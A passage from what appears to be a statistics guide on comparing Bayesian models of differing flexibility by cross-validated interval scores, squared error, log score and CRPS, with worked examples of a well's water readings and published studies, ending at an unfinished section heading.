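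In a polynomial with noise of known size and a vague prior, k approaches the leverage as the number of draws grows, and the weights have infinite variance once the leverage reaches 0.5. For the first or last of forty evenly spaced readings, the leverage is:

| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The approximation therefore breaks down first for the most flexible candidates, and its error tends to make their scores look better than they should. If none of the draws lies where the held-out posterior is concentrated, the predictive distribution stays too close to the reading. When only a few readings have too high a k, the model can be refitted without each in turn. When there are many, ten-fold cross-validation can be used instead.

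Many hierarchical models have this problem throughout. In *Small domain estimation of census coverage*, the lowest level of the model is the household, which often contains only one or two people, so each person strongly influences their own household's estimate. The model with more covariates had a slightly better leave-one-out score but worse k values, so its lead is very weak evidence that it predicts better.

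Two other shortcuts exist for hierarchical models. Sabanés Bové builds on work by Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2003) and finds in several case studies that the approximate results are typically close to exact cross-validation, and much better for judging predictions than results that reuse the full-data posterior unchanged. Zhang, Bao and Daniels (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validated Mean Estimates for Bayesian Hierarchical Regression Models*, hold the variance parameters fixed, which replaces repeated simulation with a simple optimization. The title mentions only cross-validated means, which are enough for MSPE, but the interval score also needs the spread of each prediction.

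### Cross-validation and the marginal likelihood

Bayesians can also compare models by their marginal likelihoods, which appear to involve no held-out data. The marginal likelihood p(y) is the probability density that a model gives to the whole data set, averaged over its prior. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, measures how far the data should shift belief from one model to the other.

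The marginal likelihood is in fact a record of predictions. By the rules of probability,

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

so it adds up the log scores from predicting each observation with the ones before it. (These log scores are positively oriented, so larger is better.)

If the data have no natural order, the analyst has to choose one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) propose random-fold cross-validation to avoid this. For each observation, they draw a random number between 0 and n − 1, pick that many of the other observations at random, and predict the observation from them. They average the log score over many such draws, then sum the averages over all observations. The amount of data left out is random, whereas ordinary cross-validation fixes it. They conjecture, without proof, that similar large-sample equivalences would hold if another proper score,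 such as the CRPS, replaced the log score.

Fong and Holmes prove an exact result for the log score. Let S(p) be the leave-p-out score, which is the average log score per held-out observation over every possible way of leaving out p of the n observations. Then

log p(y) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

In other words, the log marginal likelihood is n times the leave-p-out score averaged over all p. Two observations are enough to see why:

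- S(1) = ½[log p(y₁ | y₂) + log p(y₂ | y₁)]
- S(2) = ½[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂)]

Adding them gives ½[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁)] + ½[log p(y₂) + log p(y₁ | y₂)]. Each bracket equals log p(y₁, y₂), so the total does too.

The argument depends on the log score giving the same total in either order, and the interval score doesn't. Take the flat well's prior, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and two readings of 11 and 16. Predicting each reading from whatever came before it gives these totals:

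| Order | Sum of logarithmic scores | Sum of interval scores, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11, then 16 | 6.23 | 39.3 |
| 16, then 11 | 6.23 | 23.5 |

After a reading of 11, the next interval ends at 15.2 and misses 16. After a reading of 16, the next interval starts at 10.4 and contains 11. The order of the readings is irrelevant under the model, but swapping them changes the total interval score by 16. (Smaller scores are better.) Fong and Holmes prove that, within a broad class of scores, only the log score gives a total that doesn't depend on the order. An analyst can still calculate leave-p-out interval scores for any p, but their sum is not a marginal likelihood and doesn't give probabilities for the models.

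The formula also explains a known weakness of the marginal likelihood, which is that it includes scores for predictions made from little or no data. The term S(n) leaves out all the data, so it scores predictions made from the prior alone. With the well's forty readings, six of the forty terms score predictions based on five readings or fewer, too few to determine the six coefficients of a fifth-degree polynomial. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls validation sets as large as the whole data set a bit odd.

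Fong and Holmes illustrate the weakness by choosing a polynomial's degree. They simulate 100 observations from a straight line and compare degrees 0, 1 and 2 under priors of different widths for the coefficients. They also try a cumulative cross-validation score that adds up S(1), S(2) and so on but stops before the training sets become too small. Larger values are better here:

| Prior variance | Degree | Log marginal likelihood | Leaving out up to 90% | Leaving out up to 10% |
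|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.06 |
| 1 | 1 | −156.26 | −150.77 | −149.34 |
| 1 | 2 | −157.80 | −151.90 | −149.50 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −160.81 | −150.91 | −149.35 |
| 10,000 | 2 | −166.93 | −152.30 | −149.53 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood wrongly selects a constant. Both cumulative scores select the line under either prior. The line beats the quadratic by more than 1 when the score includes small training sets, but by less than 0.2 when it leaves out at most 10% of the observations. So leaving out few observations protects against a carelessly chosen prior, but makes it harder to reject an unnecessary term.

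Fong and Holmes argue that an analyst should use the same criterion to update a model and to score it. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses the likelihood, so their objection applies to scoring models by the interval score. In their view, an analyst who cares about another loss should also update with it. The mismatch matters most when every candidate model is wrong, because the posterior then concentrates on parameter values that are good for the log score and may not give the best 90% intervals. Few analysts will want to replace the posterior, and comparing ordinary posteriors by the quality of their published intervals is a defensible compromise.

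### Published uses

A literature search found no study that chose the number of knots, the polynomial degree or the number of components by cross-validated interval score. Published studies use other criteria and often choose by eye. *Estimating water levels in the High Plains Aquifer by synthesizing satellite data* (2026) chooses 300 spatial basis functions because an approximate leave-one-out criterion levels off around there, the map of groundwater changes stays stable beyond it, and more functions would slow the computation. *Irish Property Price Estimation Using A Flexible Geo-spatial Smoothing Approach* (2021) looks for an elbow in plots of squared error, explained variance and the coverage of 95% intervals, and settles on 100 knots. The plots omit interval width, so they can't show whether extra knots narrow the intervals at the same coverage.

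The closest published design is the ten-fold cross-validation in *Modeling sea-level change using errors-in-variables integrated Gaussian processes*, which scores 95% intervals on two records, one from North Carolina. The paper computes each interval from the mean and standard deviation of the simulated predictions, assuming their distribution has a standard shape. This is quicker than reading off quantiles but unsafe for skewed predictions. The paper compares a Bayesian model with a least-squares regression, which differ in kind as well as in flexibility. To choose complexity with the same design, an analyst would instead compare versions of one model with different numbers of knots.

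## How the interval score and squared error choose differently

Most published comparisons of forecasts use squared error. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology, and found that 177 of the 208 articles that scored point forecasts used squared error or a close relative such as its square root. An analyst who reports 90% intervals but chooses the model by mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is therefore following common practice. The interval score would often have led to the same model. When it wouldn't, the reason is usually the spread of the predictions.

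### What squared error grades

Suppose an outcome has mean μ and variance v, and the forecaster predicts the single number m. The expected squared error is

v + (m − μ)²

No forecaster can reduce v, and the other term is zero when m equals μ, so the best report is the mean of the predictive distribution. The formula depends on nothing else about the distribution.

In a simulation by Gneiting, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price for 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the price arises and reports its true mean each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and here the median is less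 than half the mean. A forecaster who knows what the statistician knows but reports the median has an average absolute error of 0.86. So an analyst has to decide which feature of the distribution matters before choosing a score.

The interval score has the opposite weakness, since it never uses the mean. In the same simulation, the central 90% interval runs from almost zero to 3.84 times the mean. If the highest 5% of prices doubled, the mean would rise, but the ends of that interval would stay at the same prices.

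MSPE cannot distinguish forecasts that have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose the outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and three normal forecasts have the right mean but standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. All three have an expected squared error of 1, but their expected 95% interval scores are 8.88, 4.68 and 7.84, where lower is better. The narrow forecast scores worst because its intervals miss about a third of the outcomes. The wide forecast's intervals almost never miss, but they are twice as wide as they need to be.

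### When the two rank models alike

If a normal forecast is calibrated and has the same standard deviation σ at every point, its MSPE is σ² on average. Its expected interval score is a constant times σ, as the section on the significance level showed. So

expected interval score = (4/α) φ(z) × √MSPE

and the constant is 4.13 for 90% intervals and 4.68 for 95% intervals. The square root preserves order, so the model with the lower MSPE also has the lower interval score, whatever the level.

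The formula also shows how much a wrong standard deviation raises the score. With normal errors, the expected interval score is the root mean squared error multiplied by a factor that depends only on the ratio of the stated standard deviation to the true one. At the 95% level, a stated standard deviation that is 20% too small raises the score by 10%, so a model with that fault needs a root mean squared error about 9% lower than a calibrated model's to tie with it, or an MSPE about 17% lower. A stated standard deviation half the true one raises the score by 90%. Small errors in the spread therefore rarely change the ranking unless the models' point predictions are about equally good.

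### Where the rankings part

One source of trouble is specific to flexible models. Suppose a regression has half as many coefficients as training points, and consider a new point of average leverage. Uncertainty in the coefficients then adds 0.5σ² to the prediction error, so the MSPE is 1.5σ². The analyst could set the spread of the intervals in several ways:

| Spread used for the interval | Standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals | Expected 95% score |
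|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and parameter uncertainty | 1.22σ | 95% | 5.73σ |
| True noise only | 1.00σ | 89% | 6.20σ |
| Typical error on the fitted data | 0.71σ | 74% | 9.1σ |

All three have the same point predictions, so MSPE can't distinguish them. A full Bayesian predictive distribution gives the first row automatically. The other rows come from plugging in a single best estimate of the curve, and the last row also relies on the fit to the training data, which overstates how well the model predicts new data. Since the shortfall grows with the number of coefficients, the interval score will penalize plug-in intervals most for the most flexible candidates.

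The spread can also be right on average but wrong at individual points. Suppose the readings from the well have a noise standard deviation of 0.5 in winter and 1.5 in summer, when farmers are pumping, with equally many readings from each season. Two models have the correct curve, and so the same MSPE of 1.25. One uses a constant standard deviation of 1.12, the square root of the average variance. Its 95% intervals cover nearly every winter reading but only 86% of the summer ones, so overall coverage is 93%, close to the intended 95%. Its expected score is 6.30. The other model uses the right standard deviation for each season and scores 4.68.

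Even two perfectly calibrated models can swap places. For calibrated normal forecasts, MSPE averages the square of the predictive standard deviation over the points, while the interval score averages the standard deviation itself. A few very uncertain predictions therefore weigh much more heavily in MSPE. Say that forty test points include one that lies a year past the end of the well's record. Using the figures from the first section, the fifth-degree polynomial has a predictive standard deviation of about 1.04σ at 39 points and 4.4σ at the remaining one. A line that misses a bend has errors of 1.2σ everywhere, roughly normal, and its intervals reflect this. The results are:

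| Model | MSPE | Expected 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.44σ² | 4.95σ |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 1.54σ² | 4.64σ |

Both rankings are reasonable. An analyst for whom one large error would do serious harm has some reason to prefer the line, and one who wants narrow intervals at most dates should prefer the polynomial.

### A five-point example

In an invented example, a line and a cubic each predict five held-out readings. The line's errors are 1.2, −0.9, 1.5, −1.1 and 0.8, and each of its predictions has a standard deviation of 1.2. The cubic's errors are 1.0, −0.8, 1.4, −0.9 and 0.7, and each of its predictions has a standard deviation of 0.6.

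The line's squared errors add up to 6.35 and the cubic's to 4.90, so the MSPE is 1.27 for the line and 0.98 for the cubic. The cubic is closer on every reading, and MSPE favours it. For the interval scores, each interval extends z standard deviations either side of the prediction:

| Interval | Line: misses | Line: score | Cubic: misses | Cubic: score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.79 | 5 | 3.03 | line |
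| 80% | 0 | 3.08 | 4 | 3.59 | line |
| 90% | 0 | 3.95 | 2 | 3.68 | cubic |
| 95% | 0 | 4.70 | 1 | 4.14 | cubic |

In the 80% row, the line's intervals extend 1.28 × 1.2 = 1.54 either side of its predictions, just enough to contain its largest error, so its score is the width, 3.08. The cubic's intervals extend 0.77 either side and miss four readings by 0.23, 0.03, 0.63 and 0.13. The penalties total 10 × 1.02 = 10.2, or 2.05 per reading, and adding the width of 1.54 gives a score of 3.59.

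At the 95% level, the cubic's intervals contain all but one reading, which lies 0.22 outside. The penalty for that miss is 40 times the distance, about 9.0, or 1.79 per reading. The cubic's intervals are narrower than the line's by 2.35, so the cubic still scores better.

The cubic's 95% intervals are too narrow, although this result seems to support them. The cubic's root mean squared error is 0.99, about 1.65 times its stated standard deviation. If its errors were normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.99, its 95% intervals would miss 23% of readings, often by much more than 0.22, and its expected score would be 6.9. The same calculation for the line gives 5.3. The cubic did well in the sample because its five errors happen to be similar in size, with none far out in the tails.

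The result is also fragile. If the cubic's largest error had been 1.5 instead of 1.4, its 95% score would have been 4.94 and the line would have scored better. The paired difference of 0.56 in the cubic's favour has a standard error of 1.8, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The 80% difference of 0.51 in the line's favour is little clearer, with a standard error of 1.1. MSPE is more consistent, since all five differences favour the cubic. But that isn't strong evidence with only five readings, because the random sign flips in the previous section's test would produce a result as extreme 6% of the time.

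Giving the cubic a standard deviation of 1.0 would improve its scores to 2.49, 2.80, 3.29 and 3.92, better than the line's at every level. So the line leads at 50% and 80% because the cubic's spread is too small, not because its curve is worse. An analyst should look for the cause of the cubic's overconfidence, such as a tight prior on the noise, before rejecting it. Setting the spread to match these five errors and then scoring the cubic on them again would give it an unfair advantage.

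### The case for squared error

MSPE is the right choice when the decision needs only a mean. Suppose a water authority wants the total volume in 500 wells. The expected total is the sum of the expected volumes, whatever the shapes of the distributions and even if the wells are dependent. Medians and upper quantiles generally don't add up this way. A model with the best interval score could still have biased means, so the authority should choose by MSPE.

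MSPE also has practical advantages. It needs no interval, so it can compare a Bayesian model with a method that produces only point predictions. It has no α to choose, which removes one way for an analyst to favor a preferred result. It is also less affected by simulation noise. With 1,000 independent draws from a normal predictive distribution, the standard error of the mean is 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for each end of a 95% interval.

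By the measure from the section on the significance level, squared error needs about 65 held-out points to detect a centre that is off by half a standard deviation, while the interval score needs between 70 and 200, depending on α. If polynomials differ mainly in how well their curves follow the data, MSPE may therefore identify the better one with fewer held-out points.

The 95% interval score isn't more robust to outliers than squared error. Adding one error of six standard deviations to fifty ordinary ones raises the expected total squared error by 72% and the total 95% interval score by about the same amount. It raises the total 80% score by only 28%.

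The scale of the data also matters. If the analyst takes logarithms first, squared error rewards predicting the mean of the logarithm, and converting that back doesn't give the mean on the original scale. When the logarithm is normal with standard deviation 1, the converted prediction is the median, and the true mean is 65% higher. The sum of such predictions would badly underestimate the total.

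### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) both grade the whole predictive distribution. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithmic score is

ln s + (y − m)²/(2s²) + 0.919

which contains the squared error divided by the forecast's own variance. If every candidate used the same fixed s, the logarithmic score would rank them exactly as MSPE does. Otherwise ln s rewards a narrow forecast, and dividing by s² makes errors more expensive for it.

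Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form for the CRPS of a normal forecast. With the sign reversed so that smaller is better, and with z = (y − m)/s, it is

s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For other distributions they use the identity

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. An analyst can estimate both averages directly from posterior predictive draws. The first term is the typical distance from a draw to the observation, and the second credits the forecast for half the typical distance between two draws.

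For the three forecasts with the right mean and stated standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, the expected scores are:

| Stated standard deviation | 95% interval score | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.88 | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 7.84 | 1.74 | 0.66 |

All three scores are best for the correct forecast. But the CRPS penalizes the incorrect forecasts fairly lightly, especially the narrow one, which it ranks ahead of the wide one. The logarithmic score and the 95% interval score rank the wide forecast ahead of the narrow one, since both penalize misses in the tails more heavily.

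In the five-point example, the logarithmic score is 1.54 for the line and 1.77 for the cubic, so it favours the line. The CRPS is practically tied, at 0.67 for the line and 0.66 for the cubic, because the cubic's better curve and worse spread roughly cancel out.

Detecting a standard deviation that is 20% too small takes about 190 held-out points with the logarithmic score, about 230 with the CRPS, and 260 with the interval score at its best level. Squared error can't detect the fault with any number of points. The logarithmic score is the most sensitive when the forecasts are normal, but that sensitivity is a drawback when they aren't, as a weather example from Gneiting and Raftery shows.

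Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, issued 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. Each consisted of five runs of a weather model. The average of the five runs had a root mean squared error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13, so it understated the forecast error. They turned the runs into normal forecasts, centred on the average, with a standard deviation equal to the spread times an inflation factor r. Changing r doesn't change the point predictions, so MSPE can't be used to choose it.

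The CRPS was best at r = 1.62, close to the ratio 3.30/2.13 = 1.55, and the logarithmic score was best at 2.41. For normal forecasts, the best r under the logarithmic score is the root mean square of each record's error divided by its spread. Five runs sometimes agree closely by chance, which makes the spread tiny and the ratio very large even when the error is ordinary. A few such records can push r up for all records. Choosing r by the logarithmic score therefore gives wide intervals that guard against such cases, while the CRPS gives intervals that suit ordinary days better.

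The logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed near the observed value. It also needs a density, which is awkward for rainfall, where a forecast may put a 40% probability on exactly zero. When the data take only certain values, such as well readings rounded to the nearest centimetre, a forecaster can get an excellent score by putting a tall, thin spike of density on each possible value. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a forecasting challenge in 2005. The CRPS and the interval score avoid it because such spikes hardly change the cumulative distribution function.

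### Adding the predictive variance to squared error

Since squared error ignores the spread, it is tempting to add the spread to it. Laud and Ibrahim (1995) and Gelfand and Ghosh (1998) proposed the predictive model choice criterion, which does this:

PMCC = Σ(μᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σσᵢ²

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the model's prediction for observation i. Smaller is better. The idea sounds reasonable, because an overly flexible model has uncertain predictions and so pays for its flexibility in the second sum.

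But the criterion is improper. Suppose the forecaster believes that an outcome has mean μ and variance v, and reports mean m and variance s². The expected contribution is

v + (m − μ)² + s²

and the best s² is zero. As Gneiting and Raftery point out, a forecaster who wants a good score will report a single number and claim to be certain of it. The forecasts with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 get 1.25, 2 and 5, so the most overconfident one wins. In the weather example, the criterion would choose an inflation factor of zero.

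The criterion can even give a better score to a forecast whose mean and standard deviation are both wrong. If the true standard deviation is 1, a forecast whose mean is off by 0.5 and whose standard deviation is 0.5 scores 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, while the correct forecast scores 2, and lower is better. In the five-point example, the line averages 2.71 and the cubic 1.34, so the criterion rewards the cubic for the same fault that the interval score penalizes.

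If all the candidates are calibrated, the criterion does little harm, because the expected contribution of each point is twice its predictive variance and the ranking is the same as under MSPE. But an analyst comparing models usually doesn't know whether they are calibrated. A sound way to combine squared error and predictive variance is to average (μᵢ − yᵢ)²/σᵢ² + ln σᵢ², which is twice the normal logarithmic score without its constant.

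The same mistake can get into code unnoticed. Suppose an analyst has 4,000 simulated values for a held-out reading, squares the difference between each value and the reading, and averages the results. That average equals the squared error of the predictive mean plus the variance of the simulated values, which is the improper criterion again. To get the MSPE, the analyst should average the simulated values first, then square the difference between that average and the reading.

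### Published comparisons

In studies that report both kinds of measure, the best model is often the same, and the disagreements tend to be further down the list. Risser and Turek (2020), in *Bayesian inference for high-dimensional nonstationary Gaussian processes*, compare six spatial models of precipitation at 2,311 weather stations in the contiguous United States. They divide the stations at random into ten folds and predict the logarithm of the average daily precipitation at the held-out stations:

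| Model | Covariance parameters | MSPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic: correlation depends only on distance | 3 | 0.0415 | 0.1044 |
| Anisotropic: correlation also depends on direction | 5 | 0.0406 | 0.1023 |
| Nonstationary: variance and correlation change across the country | 66 | 0.0351 | 0.0907 |
| Local fits, smoothed together | 205 | 0.0427 | 0.0959 |
| Treed: separate models for separate regions | varies | 0.0552 | 0.1073 |
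| Predictive process: approximation from 237 knots | 3 | 0.0737 | 0.1490 |

The nonstationary model is best and the predictive process worst by both MSPE and CRPS. The model built from local fits has a worse MSPE than the isotropic and anisotropic models but a better CRPS, because it lets the uncertainty differ between regions. Its expected prediction errors are small in the east and larger in the west, whereas the uncertainty of the isotropic and anisotropic models depends mainly on how close the nearest stations are. The same effect appeared in the well with noisy summers.

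The gaps warrant some caution. The local fits and the anisotropic model differ in MSPE by 0.002, while the standard deviation of MSPE across the ten folds is about 0.007. The standard errors of the paired differences would be smaller, but Risser and Turek don't report them. They also had to assume a normal predictive distribution to calculate the CRPS of the local fits and the treed model. They don't use the interval score, although they could have calculated it from the same posterior draws for the four models that have them.

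An insurance study reports both squared error and the interval score. Leão and Lobo (2023), in *A Bayesian Skew-heavy-tailed modelling for loss reserving*, predict the logarithm of the claims an insurer pays, by the year of the policy and the delay before payment. They fit eight models to 91 observations and hold out the last five calendar years, which contain another 80. The models share the same structure for the mean but differ in the distribution of the noise, which may be skewed, heavy-tailed or both. (The slash and variance-gamma distributions are alternatives to the Student t, with heavier tails than the normal.)

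| Noise distribution | Average width | Average interval score | Root mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.515 | 5.584 | 1.513 | 0.618 |
| Student t | 4.137 | 5.405 | 1.404 | 0.578 |
| Slash | 4.354 | 5.527 | 1.480 | 0.595 |
| Variance-gamma | 4.228 | 5.451 | 1.431 | 0.587 |
| Skew-normal | 4.019 | 5.289 | 1.378 | 0.575 |
| Skew-t | 3.743 | 5.232 | 1.329 | 0.564 |
| Skew-slash | 4.012 | 5.316 | 1.612 | 0.617 |
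| Skew-variance-gamma | 3.856 | 5.284 | 1.351 | 0.575 |

The skew-t model is best on every measure. Its intervals are the narrowest but have the largest average penalty for misses, 1.49 compared with 1.07 for the normal model. Its interval score is still the best because the reduction in width outweighs the extra penalty.

Apart from the skew-slash model, the interval score and squared error rank the models in exactly the same order. The skew-slash model is fourth by interval score and last by squared error. One explanation is that its heavy tails pull some of its predictive means a long way from the outcomes while leaving the quantiles alone. But the squared-error column may not be an ordinary squared error. In the paper's simulated data set, the average interval score of the normal model equals its average width, 5.3, so its intervals contained every outcome. Yet its root mean squared error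 is 17.0, which is hard to reconcile with intervals of that width. If the calculation for the insurance data averaged over simulated values, it would have added the predictive variance, and a heavy-tailed model would have suffered most. (The paper's printed formula for the CRPS also swaps two of its terms.)

The skew-t model's lead over the skew-variance-gamma model is also small, at 0.05 or about 1%, and Leão and Lobo give no standard errors. With eighty related observations, the table is reasonable evidence for allowing skewness, since each skewed model has a better interval score than its symmetric counterpart, but much weaker evidence for one skewed distribution over another.

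Two studies of AI progress use other scores. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) model how the accuracy of image classifiers depends on computing power, training data and year of publication. Their modest data set, built on an earlier one of 124 classifiers, contained little information about the effect of training data. Without a prior, about 5% of their resampled data sets gave unrealistic values for this effect. They therefore used normal priors centred on zero and chose the variances that gave the best average logarithmic score in leave-one-out cross-validation, which were 1 for the intercepts and 0.09 for the slopes.

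This is also a choice of complexity, because a narrow prior holds the slopes close to zero and makes the model stiffer, as removing knots does for a spline. The logarithmic score is sensible here because it evaluates the estimated noise as well as the curve. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single best value for each parameter, so their held-out predictions probably left out parameter uncertainty. With six coefficients and roughly a hundred observations, that would make the predictive standard deviation only about 3% too small. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That is now a historical figure for image classification up to 2022.

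*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies a similar approach to text, but chooses by squared error. Its main comparison has ninety candidates, which are fifteen forms of the model, each with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The study leaves out one language model at a time and predicts how well it performs on a standard text benchmark. The chosen form, which assumes the same rate of progress on all three benchmarks, has a mean squared error of 0.04856 at its best regularization strength. A more flexible form, which gives each benchmark its own rate, has a slightly lower error of 0.04848.

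The gap is less than 0.2%. Changing the regularization of the chosen form from one strength to the next moves its error by up to 0.0017, about twenty times the gap. The squared errors therefore give no reason to think that either form predicts better, so preferring the simpler one is easy to defend. But they support including some progress over time, since the versions without any have errors of at least 0.063.

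Squared error is less helpful for judging the uncertainty that the study reports. The study's main result is that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval is for a parameter, so no held-out observation can test it directly. But the candidate forms also imply prediction intervals for each held-out language model, which the analyst could have scored using the same fits. Two forms with nearly equal squared errors might have had clearly different interval scores, particularly if one predicted older and newer models with different accuracy.

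## Checking the chosen model

Cross-validation finds the best of the candidates, but all of them may be poor. An analyst can't tell this from the score alone, because no fixed value marks a good forecast and noisier data give higher scores. The analyst should therefore run several checks on the chosen model before publishing its intervals.

### Coverage, width and the two penalties

The simplest check is to report four numbers beside the average score: the coverage, the average width, and the average penalties for readings below and above the interval. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes the same split for the weighted interval score. The table gives expected values for 90% intervals when the outcomes are normal with standard deviation σ:

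| Forecast | Coverage | Width | Penalty below | Penalty above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 3.29σ | 0.42σ | 0.42σ | 4.13σ |
| Standard deviation 30% too small | 75% | 2.30σ | 1.24σ | 1.24σ | 4.78σ |
| Standard deviation 40% too large | 98% | 4.61σ | 0.07σ | 0.07σ | 4.75σ |
| Centre too high by σ | 74% | 3.29σ | 3.13σ | 0.03σ | 6.45σ |

The narrow and wide forecasts have almost the same score, and the narrow and off-centre forecasts have almost the same coverage, but the penalties distinguish all three. Intervals that are too narrow miss on both sides, while off-centre intervals miss mostly on one. For a correct normal forecast, the two penalties together add about a quarter to the width at the 90% level and about a fifth at the 95% level. If they add much more, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. If they add much less, the intervals are too wide.

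With forty readings, correct 90% intervals miss eight or more about 4% of the time, so eight misses are reasonable grounds for concern. If there are six misses, all six fall on the same side by chance only 3% of the time.

When intervals are too narrow, the analyst should first look for uncertainty that the calculation left out, such as parameters fixed at their best estimates. If the code is right, the noise model may need heavier tails or a looser prior. Intervals that are too wide often come from a curve that is too stiff.

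One-sided misses may come from skewed data. If the outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a normal forecast with the right mean and standard deviation has 90% intervals that cover 93% of outcomes, close to the target, but every miss is above the interval. The expected score is 4.71, compared with 3.97 for the correct central interval. A skewed noise distribution would fix this. One-sided misses can also appear in forecasts made only from past readings, when the model has not yet adjusted to a recent fall in the water level. In that case the curve needs changing, and wider intervals would only hide the problem.

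### Calibration within groups

Intervals can have the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage in particular conditions. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulated series, the intervals that were narrowest on average covered 95% of outcomes overall but far fewer when the noise was large. The model for the well with noisy summers has the same problem if it uses one noise level all year, since its 90% intervals cover only 78% of summer readings.

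The analyst can compute coverage separately by season, by part of the record and by interval width. Choosing the groups in advance is best, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that looks bad. Small groups also give weak evidence. With twenty readings per season, correct intervals miss five or more in a given season about 4% of the time. A check that flags five or more misses in summer would detect the faulty model in only 46% of data sets. The sizes of the held-out errors give stronger evidence, because the summer errors would typically be three times as large as the winter ones.

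With more data, the analyst can measure this kind of fault without choosing groups. Allen and colleagues call an interval forecast auto-calibrated if, among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a particular interval, a share α/2 of outcomes fall below it and α/2 above. This is hard to test directly because most intervals appear only once. They therefore test a slightly weaker property, isotonic calibration, by splitting the average interval score into three terms:

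1. Take the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of all the outcomes together, and give every observation that same interval. The average score of this forecast is the uncertainty, UNC, which doesn't depend on the model.
2. Fit the outcomes to the forecast intervals by isotonic distributional regression. This method assumes only that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, where "higher" means that neither end is lower. The fit gives each observation a recalibrated interval.
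3. Subtract the average score of the recalibrated intervals from UNC. The result is the discrimination, DSC, which measures how much information the forecasts contain about the outcomes.
4. Subtract the same average from the model's original average score. The result is the miscalibration, MCB, which is the cost of stating the wrong ends.

The terms then add up exactly:

average interval score = UNC − DSC + MCB

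Allen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 rounds of the forecasting game from the first section, with 90% intervals. The climatological forecaster, who ignores the available information, scored 5.92 with almost no discrimination or miscalibration, so UNC was about 5.9. The ideal forecaster scored 4.23 with almost no miscalibration, so its discrimination was about 1.7. A forecaster who always gets the sign of μ wrong scored 14.55. Its discrimination was zero because its intervals go up when the outcomes go down, so its miscalibration was about 8.6.

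One of their case studies predicts how many comments a Facebook post will receive, with 8,190 posts held out for testing. All eight methods produce 90% intervals, and all eight cover between 89% and 91% of posts. Five of them are:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 8.87 | 12.59 |
| Random forests | 91% | 1.87 | 7.39 | 9.26 |
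| Local random forests | 90% | 1.62 | 5.94 | 7.56 |
| Conformalised quantile network | 90% | 1.11 | 5.06 | 6.17 |
| Quantile network | 89% | 1.57 | 2.77 | 4.34 |

The quantile network is a neural network that predicts the two ends of the interval directly. The conformalised version also adjusts them on separate data to get the right overall coverage. Its interval score is worse than the plain network's, though it would be better by the usual standard of width at equal coverage, since its intervals are 29% narrower and its coverage is on target. Its score is worse because values outside its intervals miss by about 2.5 on average, compared with about 1.3 for the plain network.

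Local random forests, which vary the interval width from post to post, have almost perfect coverage and fairly narrow intervals. Their discrimination is similar to the quantile network's, so most of the 3.2 gap between the two methods' scores is due to miscalibration. None of the eight methods was isotonically calibrated.

Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500 observations for the split, so a well with forty readings has too few. The split is also less effective when many intervals lie inside one another, because the regression can't order those intervals. On the Facebook data, it could order only about 59% of the quantile network's pairs of intervals.

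If the analyst knows which condition causes the problem, the best remedy is to put it in the model, for example by giving summer its own noise level. If not, the method in *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (Cabezas, Otto and colleagues, 2024) can search for the conditions. It fits a regression tree to the sizes of the errors on separate calibration data. The tree divides the cases into regions with similar errors, and each region gets its own interval width.

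In simulations with 20 features and 90% intervals, every method had close to 90% coverage overall. When the noise depended on a single feature, the coverage of constant-width intervals at individual points was off by 6.6 percentage points on average. One tree reduced this error to 2.9 percentage points and a forest reduced it to 1.7. When the noise depended on five features, the single tree barely helped, and its average error was 6.4 percentage points.

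Each region also needs at least 19 calibration points for a finite 95% interval, or nine for a finite 90% interval. Forty readings could support only two or three regions, and their interval widths would be very rough.

### When a few readings decide the average

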